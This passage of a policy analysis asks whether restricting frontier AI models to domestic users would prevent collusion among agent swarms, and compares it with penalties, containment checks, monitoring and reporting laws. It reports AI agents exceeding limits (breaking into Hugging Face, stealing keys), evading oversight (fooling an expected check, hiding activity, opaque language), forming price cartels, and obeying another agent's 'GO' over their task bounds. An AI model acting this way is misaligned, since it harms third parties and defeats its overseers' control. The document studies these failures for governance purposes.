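possible pairs. With 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 pairs. If 600 of them belong to foreign users and the rule removes them, the remaining 400 form only 79,800 pairs. The rule would remove 60% of the agents but 84% of the pairs.

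The calculation works only if different users' agents mix freely. If ten users instead run 100 agents each and keep them apart from everyone else's, each group has 4,950 pairs, for a total of 49,500. Excluding six users leaves 19,800 pairs, a 60% drop, the same as the drop in agents. More importantly, the four remaining groups are as large as before.

Limiting models to domestic users fails completely when one domestic operator runs thousands of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its July test. Even 10,000 agents form almost 50 million pairs, about 100 times as many as the original 1,000, and the limit would not remove any of them. Domestic operators could also start 600 more agents, perhaps on computers that foreign customers no longer used, which would bring the number of pairs back to 499,500.

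Counting pairs also exaggerates how much contact a swarm needs. On a message board, each agent only has to reach the board, so 400 agents need 400 connections, not 79,800. What matters more is whether any agent starts a board that the others can find. If, as in the earlier example, each stuck agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

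| Stuck agents | Chance that at least one starts a board |
|---|---|
| 400 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Cutting the number of agents from 1,000 to 400 roughly halves the risk in this example. But an operator with 10,000 stuck agents is almost certain to get a message board, whether or not it serves foreign customers.

A better version of the argument counts operators instead of agents. Supporters of the rule could reasonably argue that fewer operators means fewer chances for someone to make a mistake. Suppose 100 organisations run large swarms and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of one. The expected number of such accidents is two a year. If 60 of those organisations are foreign and the rule stops them from running swarms, the expected number falls to 0.8.

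Limiting frontier models to domestic users might not reduce the number of accidents. The evidence so far suggests that some organisations are riskier than others and that foreign ones would not stop running agents if they lost access. In the worst incidents, developers or testers were running very capable models with some safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot normally do. Foreign organisations could also move their swarms to open-weight models, where an American developer would no longer be able to see or stop accidents.

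### Would foreign-run agents still meet domestic ones?

Even if an American model were limited to domestic users, American agents could still interact with foreigners' agents on the same websites, code repositories and marketplaces. The wiki that the supposed OpenAI agents used was German, and AISI's agents left messages for others on GitHub, an American site. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a risk to monitor.

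Websites would struggle to separate agents by country. According to collusion.wiki, some agents on the German wiki connected through rented cloud servers or Tor. A site can block Tor, but traffic from a rented server in Virginia looks American no matter who is using the server.

The rule might make some of these meetings less dangerous. Copies of one model seem to coordinate better than different models do, at least in simple games. If American agents ran on Claude and foreign agents on Kimi, they might find it harder to work together than if they all ran on Claude. But the evidence on mixed groups is limited, and Claude, Kimi and GPT agents have agreed on prices in a simulated market. Distillation could also make foreign models behave more like American ones, though nobody has tested whether it makes them better at cooperating.

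Agents don't have to cooperate to influence one another. Anderson cites 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari on malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. A popular website could also carry the kind of shared trigger Anderson warns about. An American agent that reads such text is at risk whether an American or a foreigner put it there. Preventing this would require limits on what agents can read and write, which a rule about users does not impose.

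Contact with outsiders can also undermine the rule itself. The criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed its API keys for several developers' models. A domestic company that lets its agents read text from strangers could leak its keys to a restricted model in the same way.

### What commentators have concluded

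Commentators have said little about what agent collusion implies for nationality rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) came close to making the connection on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It linked the rise of autonomous agents to a turn away from light regulation and reported that the United States and China were considering blocking access to their best AI. But it presented these restrictions as a response to rising stakes between the two countries, not as a way to stop agents from cooperating.

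After the attack, Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued that the debate should shift from who may have AI to what AI does. The agents had run on American chips in an American data centre for an American company. Chatham House also noted that the incident happened inside a private research environment, before the government's voluntary review of new models would begin.

The objection was aimed mainly at a proposed American ban on Chinese models, but it also applies to keeping foreigners away from American ones, since neither policy would have changed how OpenAI tested its agents. A supporter of access rules could reply that a rule that stopped another case like GTG-1002 would be worth having even if it did nothing about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. That is a good defence of the rule as a measure against misuse, but it gives up the claim that the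 rule would prevent collusion.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, calls restricting exports of American AI "a highly dubious exercise" but says little about why. Most of his argument is about imports. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Sherman concludes that governments should not judge a model's effect on security by its country of origin. The episode also weakens the fourth premise, since a freely available Chinese model was good enough for serious security work.

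Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, took a more favourable view of access controls in general. He said American developers should "rethink the architecture of access" instead of removing safeguards, according to Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. His approach would allow developers to give vetted defenders more freedom than the public, and it does not require excluding foreigners.

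People who have studied agent groups closely tend to propose remedies that apply to everyone. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, called for shared minimum standards so that models are no longer inclined to cheat on tests, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She considers relying on better sandboxes alone a "losing battle" because agents will keep getting more capable.

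Emergence AI, the company behind the simulated towns, also focuses on how people build and constrain agents. According to Verdict, after its first study the company called for guardrails based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. Yang, in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, reports that agents in the second study's simulated worlds tried to hide what they were doing and developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. Those agents ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all American models that a domestic-only rule would leave available to Americans.

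## What does excluding foreign users cost?

A government could adopt a domestic-only access rule to reduce misuse even if the rule does little about collusion, so its harms still matter. The 18 days in June 2026 provide fairly good evidence of who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but much less evidence of the long-term harms. Most of what people said about those harms at the time was prediction.

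The June cutoff was also an odd test of excluding foreign users, because Anthropic cut off Americans too. The only difference in access came between 26 and 30 June, when some American organisations could use Mythos 5 and foreign ones could not.

### Foreign staff and foreign testers

| Group | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | The order barred them from both models | 14 days for Mythos 5, 18 for Fable 5 |
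| Britain's AISI | The order covered it, but there is no public confirmation that it lost access | Unknown, but it had Mythos 5 by 25 July |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | It lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered | It began testing Mythos 5 in September |
| Public users of Fable 5 | Anthropic switched the model off worldwide | Until 1 July, or slightly later through some cloud providers |

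Anthropic's foreign staff got Mythos 5 back four days before Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote in the letter allowing this that he had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and found suitable safeguards in place.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much safety research the ban delayed. It lasted only two weeks, and the staff could still work on Anthropic's older models. A permanent rule would delay more research, since a company would need a licence or an exemption before a foreign researcher could examine its newest model.

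It is less clear whether AISI lost access. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release and that they were now unavailable worldwide. The minister did not say whether this included AISI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute was using Mythos 5 in tests it ran from 25 to 28 July, so any interruption lasted six weeks at most.

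Losing such a tester could matter. In April, AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A member of the Lords said AISI had also found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The minister did not confirm this. If it is true, a foreign tester can find such flaws but has little power over a release, since Anthropic released the models anyway.

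The longer interruption came after the order had ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it gave access to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports concern inside AISI.

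ENISA's delay also had more than one cause. Anthropic had agreed to give it access by 1 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but ENISA waited until September. The order accounts for only 18 days of the delay. The White House was reportedly choosing who could use the newest models from mid-July, which may explain some of the rest.

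Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. A supporter of access rules could reply that the United States should expand its own testing capacity instead of relying on Britain's. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such exclusions because the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so Mythos 5.1 may be an exception.

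### Defenders in allied countries

Companies that use AI to find and fix flaws complained within days. Four days after the order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The cybersecurity company ESET said critical systems across Europe "just… stopped" overnight, according to Kiara (2026) of European Cloud.

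ESET was probably exaggerating. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so few critical systems could have depended on them yet, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Some allied defenders had also lacked access before the June directive. Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained that British banks could not use Mythos to test their defences. He said this after Trump postponed signing his executive order on AI but before the directive.

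In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If defenders have about that long to fix flaws before attackers can freely download an equally good model, the 18 days they lost were roughly a tenth of their head start. A permanent rule would take away the whole head start from defenders abroad.

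American defenders could still protect foreigners by fixing widely used software. If an American company finds a flaw in Linux, a bank in Frankfurt gets the fix too. But nobody in the United States is likely to search for flaws in software the bank wrote for itself, so the bank's own staff would need the model to do that.

Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). That position makes sense if the worry was that a model might leak through a foreign partner. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the order to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos.

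But ten days later, the department exempted more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. A British engineer at one of them could then use Mythos 5, while the British government's security staff could not. The administration had apparently decided to trust certain employers, which is a form of vetting, and it could have vetted British employers too.

Excluded defenders also had alternatives. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission said it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, while it negotiated for access to Mythos.

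SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* collected advice for British companies. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, told them to treat AI models as external dependencies, as they already treat cloud providers. That means knowing which of their systems would fail if a model suddenly became unavailable. Chris Newton-Smith, another chief executive, said companies had rarely tested this. Many of the experts consulted still found the American restrictions understandable, given the risk that attackers would bypass the models' safeguards.

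A University of Surrey paper recommends seeking guarantees of access from governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would have been little help in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised customers. The paper also advises countries to keep paying for basic security, which still prevents many attacks.

### Did foreign customers switch to Chinese models?

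During the dispute, many people predicted that the restrictions would drive customers to China. The best-known figures seem to support this prediction. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Chinese developers' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to over 50% by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, puts their share above 60% by August and says Chinese models took the top five places for the first time in July.

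Most of this growth came before the order could have had much effect. The share rose by about four percentage points a month in the year to June and by about five a month over the next two months, but the figures are too rough for that difference to mean much. OpenRouter's customers also include Americans, and people who use a service that makes switching easy are probably quicker to switch than a typical business.

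Companies that switched to Chinese models tended to give cost as the reason. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save money. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Shopify, which runs online shops, also adopted Chinese models to cut costs. Lindy and Coinbase are American, so fear of losing access as foreigners can't explain their decisions.

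A survey of German companies suggests that most foreign customers kept using American providers. Kiara reports that the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, surveyed 5,600 firms in July and found that 88% used American cloud services, software or AI, and 31% depended on them heavily. Only 32% considered this dependence very risky. Of the firms aware of the risks, 42% planned to do nothing about them. Those that acted mostly took modest steps, such as trying European or open-source products.

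The survey covers all American digital services, so it does not show how many firms replaced an American AI model. It also measures plans, which companies may not carry out. But it found no rush to leave American services, even though it came only weeks after the shutdown, when fear of another should have been near its height.

At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, several big European companies and governments said they were moving contracts from American providers to European ones, not Chinese ones, according to The Innovator. Deals of that size usually take months to negotiate, so some of the decisions probably predated the order.

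*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that exclusion will push countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. This trend began before June. In February, for example, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model.

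The June order was a weak test of this prediction because it left customers with easy substitutes. A French company that lost Fable 5 could immediately switch to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A lasting rule that covered every American frontier model would give the company a much stronger reason to switch to a Chinese one.

### What would switching mean for collusion?

If excluded customers moved to open-weight models, their agents would be harder to monitor. No study has measured how this would affect collusion, so any claim about the effect is an inference.

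Suppose a delivery company in Lyon runs 1,000 agents on Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. If the company's agents began exchanging messages with a supplier's agents that also ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would have both sides of the conversation. If both companies then moved to Kimi K3 on their own servers, they would run just as many agents, but each company would have only its own side, and only if it kept records. They might not think to ask for each other's records.

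Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. This probably matters more for misuse than for collusion, because safeguards against harmful requests don't reliably stop agents from colluding. Fable 5, for example, formed cartels in most of Andon Labs' business simulations. For collusion, the loss of records is probably the bigger problem.

Records only help if someone reads them. OpenAI had all its agents' messages in July and still did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Records are also not always lost when customers use an open-weight model, since many rent one from a hosting company that may keep its own records.

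Some switches could even reduce coordination. In the message-board experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash posted far less than GPT-6 Astra and about as much as Claude Fable 5.1. A customer that moved from Astra to DeepSeek might get agents that post less, and one that moved from Fable might see little change. But the experiment did not mix models, so it is weak evidence of how agents from different companies would interact.

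### Cooperation between governments

Governments can share reports of an incident without sharing the model involved, but such reports are harder to check without access to the model. If American officials told Britain that a new model's agents had built a message board, AISI would need the model to test whether they would do so again under other conditions.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that countries would need in a crisis caused by AI. This was a forecast, published two days after the order ended. There are some early signs of strain. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the American government to share information earlier,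 before taking similar steps. They were asking for more cooperation, though, and none is reported to have threatened to withdraw.

The opposing view is that control over access gives the United States bargaining power. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies for AI and critical minerals. The restrictions therefore did not stop allies from cooperating, but they may not have caused the cooperation, since Europe had its own reasons to want secure supplies.

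The EU also refused to bargain over its laws in exchange for access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls so that countries could apply similar standards.

Allies have bargaining power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes European politicians' calls for AI sovereignty, but Europe may not need to build a rival model to improve its position. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build one. He told The Decoder that it should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all make things that American AI companies need for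 their chips. If these countries answered an access rule with restrictions of their own, the rule would hurt American developers too.

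## Which measures act on collusion directly?

Some measures act on the causes of collusion whatever the user's nationality. They can make price-fixing unprofitable, close a channel between agents, or let an agent report that its task is impossible. The best evidence is for enforceable rules, and it comes from simulated markets. Most of the others are still plans or are based on lessons from the July attack.

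| Measure | What it changes | Who must act | Evidence so far | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with automatic penalties | The profit from colluding | Whoever runs the marketplace | One controlled experiment, plus simulations | Places where nobody can impose a penalty |
| Rewards for reporting collusion | Agents' interest in keeping quiet | Marketplaces and developers | Mostly theory | Agents that do not know they are colluding |
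| Separate logins and workspaces | Shared channels | Whoever runs the agents | Records of the July attack | Public websites |
| Training agents to stop, and to distrust strangers | Pressure from impossible tasks and from peers | Developers | No published results | Models already in use |
| Testing agents in groups | Nothing directly, but it can reveal a problem early | Developers and outside testers | Small experiments | Rare events |
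| Incident reports and investigations | Nothing directly, but they can reveal causes | Governments and outside investigators | The August reports | Incidents below the legal threshold |
| Vetting how operators contain agents | Careless operation | Developers and governments | None | Open-weight models |

### Rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* tested whether rules could stop agents from dividing up a market. Two firms run by language models sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. They could not message each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements:

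- no rules against collusion
- a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt
- published rules with automatic penalties.

A simple program enforced the published rules by checking each round's public results for signs of collusion. A suspected firm first received a warning. If the signs continued, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it. The last resort was to suspend the firm for several rounds. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines.

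The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), partly by how far each firm specialised in one product. Suppose that under competition a firm would make 60 units of one product and 40 of the other. If it makes 80 and 20 instead, the gap between its two outputs triples, which is enough for a grade of 4.

| Grade | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
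| 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5 under the enforced rules. The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Similarly, some of Google's mathematics agents decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff.

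The enforced rules worked at least partly through the actions the program took. It issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The paper gives a condition for when penalties should deter collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the program catches the firm, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier bottled-water example, colluding brought each firm an extra 200 per round. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the penalty must cost at least 800. If it is 5%, the penalty must cost at least 4,000, which is more than a colluding firm earns in two rounds.

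The result may overstate how much buyers would gain. The program punished firms for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade collusion. Agents could therefore have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while still keeping prices high. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall. The researchers acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. They also say the rules still need to be tested with more firms and with agents that can talk.

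### Would penalties have worked in July?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no profits to fine, but OpenAI could have failed any agent that used the message board. The agents' behaviour suggests that threatening to do so can backfire. They wrongly expected a second check on their answers and spent days trying to fool it. The expected penalty made them hide their cheating instead of stopping.

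A permanent penalty can also remove an agent's reason to behave. Agents that believed they were already "poisoned" thought they had little left to lose, and at least one agreed to end its own run early for the group. The credits in *Institutional AI* are meant to avoid this problem by letting a fined firm still gain from competing honestly.

Penalties also need someone with the power to impose them. A marketplace can fine or remove a seller, but the volunteer who ran the German wiki could only delete pages, and the agents responded by making backups.

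### Tools from competition law

Idowu and colleagues compare the main tools against cartels with possible versions for AI agents. They cover penalties, leniency, audits, market design and governance.

Leniency gives the first member of a cartel to confess a reduced penalty or none. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents. A marketplace promises to make up the lost revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others punish it with price cuts of their own. If the promise is credible, every agent has an incentive to cut first, the cartel collapses, and the marketplace never has to pay.

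This works by turning cartel members against one another, so it works better on sellers than on the July agents, which had little reason to betray their peers. The few agents that considered telling a human might still have used a simple reporting channel. Such a channel is easy to set up, but it is useless unless someone watches it and can act, as Google's unread complaints showed.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could also abuse such a scheme by filing false reports against competitors, or by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent may also fail to detect that it is colluding, in which case it would not confess.

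Auditors look for coordination after it has happened. Copies of one model may act alike without communicating, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of collusion. Auditors can replay the situation with the suspected communication channel removed. If the agents still make the same choices, the channel probably was not the cause. Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect one.

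Market rules can be designed to make collusion hard. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly undercut the others, who find out too late to stop it. A marketplace can also delay or blur the information that sellers get about their rivals' prices. This is one of the few measures that act on tacit collusion, because agents can't match rivals' prices to the penny without seeing them. But buyers need to see prices too, and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer.

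Mixing models might also help, but the evidence conflicts. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues, who found less collusion with more agents and more varied algorithms. In *Institutional AI*, however, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Without rules, the worst average grade, 3.60, came from a mixed pair of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

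All these tools are hard to apply to an agent because its identity is easy to change. A developer can change a banned agent slightly and send it back under a new name, while a company that a court bans from a market cannot easily become a different company. Penalties therefore work better on the person or company that runs the agent, because they have money and a reputation to lose.

### What OpenAI changed

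OpenAI controlled nearly everything that made the July attack possible, including the shared software store, the test and the models' training. Its plan after the attack covers security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response.

The security changes close channels that agents can use to communicate. OpenAI had already removed the shared login from new research runs in early July, but within days the agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI therefore also plans to put high-risk agents in stronger sandboxes, place two independent barriers between them and other systems, and isolate or replace the services they share. It is also expanding automated monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says the new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it revised the system after the attack, when it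 knew what to look for.

The training changes act on the agents' motives. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This would give an agent with an impossible task an honest way to succeed. It could also teach agents to give up too early, because an agent may not be able to tell a hard task from an impossible one.

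OpenAI is also training agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority over them. One episode from July shows why. An agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

This training has to be selective, because a model that trusts every other agent is easy to recruit into collusion, but OpenAI still wants its agents to follow instructions from the agents they officially work with. OpenAI has not published results that show whether its new training does both.

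OpenAI's changes to incident response address the warnings missed in May and June. It now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to alert senior staff, and to state more clearly who can stop a test. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These measures are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A company under pressure from competitors has a reason to cut back on these measures once public attention fades, which is an argument for outside checks.

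### Testing agents in groups

OpenAI plans to expand its tests of how agents interact, which could reveal problems that tests of single agents miss. Idowu and colleagues suggest testing a group of agents in simulations, then in small trials, before using it where the stakes are high.

Group tests have to be large to catch rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a stuck agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a message board. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a tester would need about 3,000 stuck agents, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

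Testers can avoid much of this cost by starting the conversation themselves. Eichhorn and colleagues did this by leaving a note from a supposed peer in a shared folder. If nine out of ten agents would join an existing board, a test with ten agents will almost certainly catch at least one doing so. Such a test measures how agents respond to a board but not how often they would create one, so a developer also needs tests in which no board is supplied.

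The timing of tests also matters. A test just before release would not have covered the model that drove the July attack, because it was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI now says it will test models throughout development, including those it only uses internally. These tests need strong containment, because both the July attack and the British incident began as tests.

### Independent investigations

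When containment fails, someone has to find out why. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
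- read complete records of what the agents did
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents.

METR also suggests retraining models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That could show how much OpenAI's teamwork training contributed to the message boards.

METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, far longer than its own six days at OpenAI.

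The company also decided what outsiders could see. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's access to any information, and requested a list of every website its agents had used to coordinate. An investigator with legal powers could demand such records rather than ask for them. Bonta's office has some of this power. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua, and its lawsuit later alleged far more incidents than the company had disclosed.

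A lawsuit is a poor substitute for routine investigation because it comes after the harm and gives a company reasons to say as little as possible. It also covers only one company, while METR's May report on four developers had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

### Would state reporting laws have covered the attack?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for such an incident, according to Mission Local.

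This is because the law covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Agents that break into a company and steal its passwords have not injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The German wiki and the British test caused no known injuries, so they would probably have fallen outside the law too.

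Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, but companies can have trade secrets removed from them. The state will start publishing summaries in 2027.

New York and Illinois passed similar laws, but neither had taken effect by the time of the attack. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

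| Law | In force | Main duties | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | No report required, according to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Too early |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Too early |

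New York's shorter deadline would not have made much difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after connecting the attack to its agents. The delay came before anyone had made that connection. A duty to report would have mattered more for the wiki, which OpenAI reportedly knew about for weeks before outsiders revealed it. But that duty would have to cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

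A lower threshold would also produce many trivial reports, since agents often try to cheat on tests. A rule could limit these by requiring a report only when agents with separate tasks communicate without permission and then reach a system outside the test. That rule would have covered OpenAI's agents by late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The audits in Illinois may be more useful than any deadline, because an auditor does not have to wait for an injury. An auditor could have asked in June why thousands of agents shared a login that let them write files. Whether audits go into such detail will depend on the standards auditors apply.

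OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to the blogger Goryachev. The company cited its own July disclosure as the reason.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law with stronger powers. Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

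Resident evaluators are the measure most relevant to collusion. Outsiders arrived at OpenAI after the attack, but evaluators already working there might have seen the notes in May and understood them sooner than the staff did. They would need access to training runs as well as finished models, and someone outside the company to report to. The power to block training would help only if somebody noticed a problem. The waiting period would give testers time to study how a new model behaves in groups, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing a prototype.

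David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it can afford and smaller competitors cannot. The size of this advantage depends on the rule. Monitoring costs grow with the number of agents a company runs, so a small company pays less. An audit or a resident evaluator costs any company a similar amount, which burdens a small one much more. New York deals with this by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

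That exemption has a drawback, since a small company can rent enough computing power to run thousands of agents. But Sacks's objection is about who would gain from the plan, and a rule that benefits Anthropic can still make a swarm less likely to escape.

### Vetting how operators contain their agents

Developers already use trusted access programmes to decide who can use the models with the fewest safeguards. They mainly consider who the applicants are and what the model would be used for, such as defending critical infrastructure. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme so that Hugging Face could improve its defences.

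Such vetting is useful against misuse, because a criminal group is unlikely to pass, but much less useful against unsanctioned coordination. OpenAI and AISI would pass almost any check of identity or purpose, and both lost control of agents in July.

A check of how an operator contains its agents would ask different questions:

- Can agents with separate tasks write anywhere that other agents can read?
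- Does each agent have its own login, with no more access than its task requires?
- Who can stop a run, and how quickly?
- Does anyone remove what agents leave behind before the next run starts?

OpenAI would have done badly on all four in the weeks around the attack. Its agents shared a software store and, until days before the attack, a login. Staff were slow to stop tests, and some agents used a key that earlier agents had left behind. AISI stopped its runs faster, but it had not told its agents to leave real people alone.

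A passport check would have revealed none of this, because a person's nationality has little to do with how carefully they run a thousand agents. An inspection of the operator's practices tests that more directly. An operator that fails an inspection can also fix the problem and try again, whereas a foreign engineer excluded by a nationality rule can do little but wait for a green card.

Containment checks, however, are slower and more expensive. Inspectors could examine the hundred or so institutions on the June list, but not the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5. They could concentrate on operators that run thousands of agents at once or switch safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July. Developers would also need an outside inspector, since no company can be relied on to deny itself access to its own model.

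No study has compared operators that passed such a check with others, so its effect is uncertain. The check also works only where someone can refuse access, so it does not work for open-weight models.
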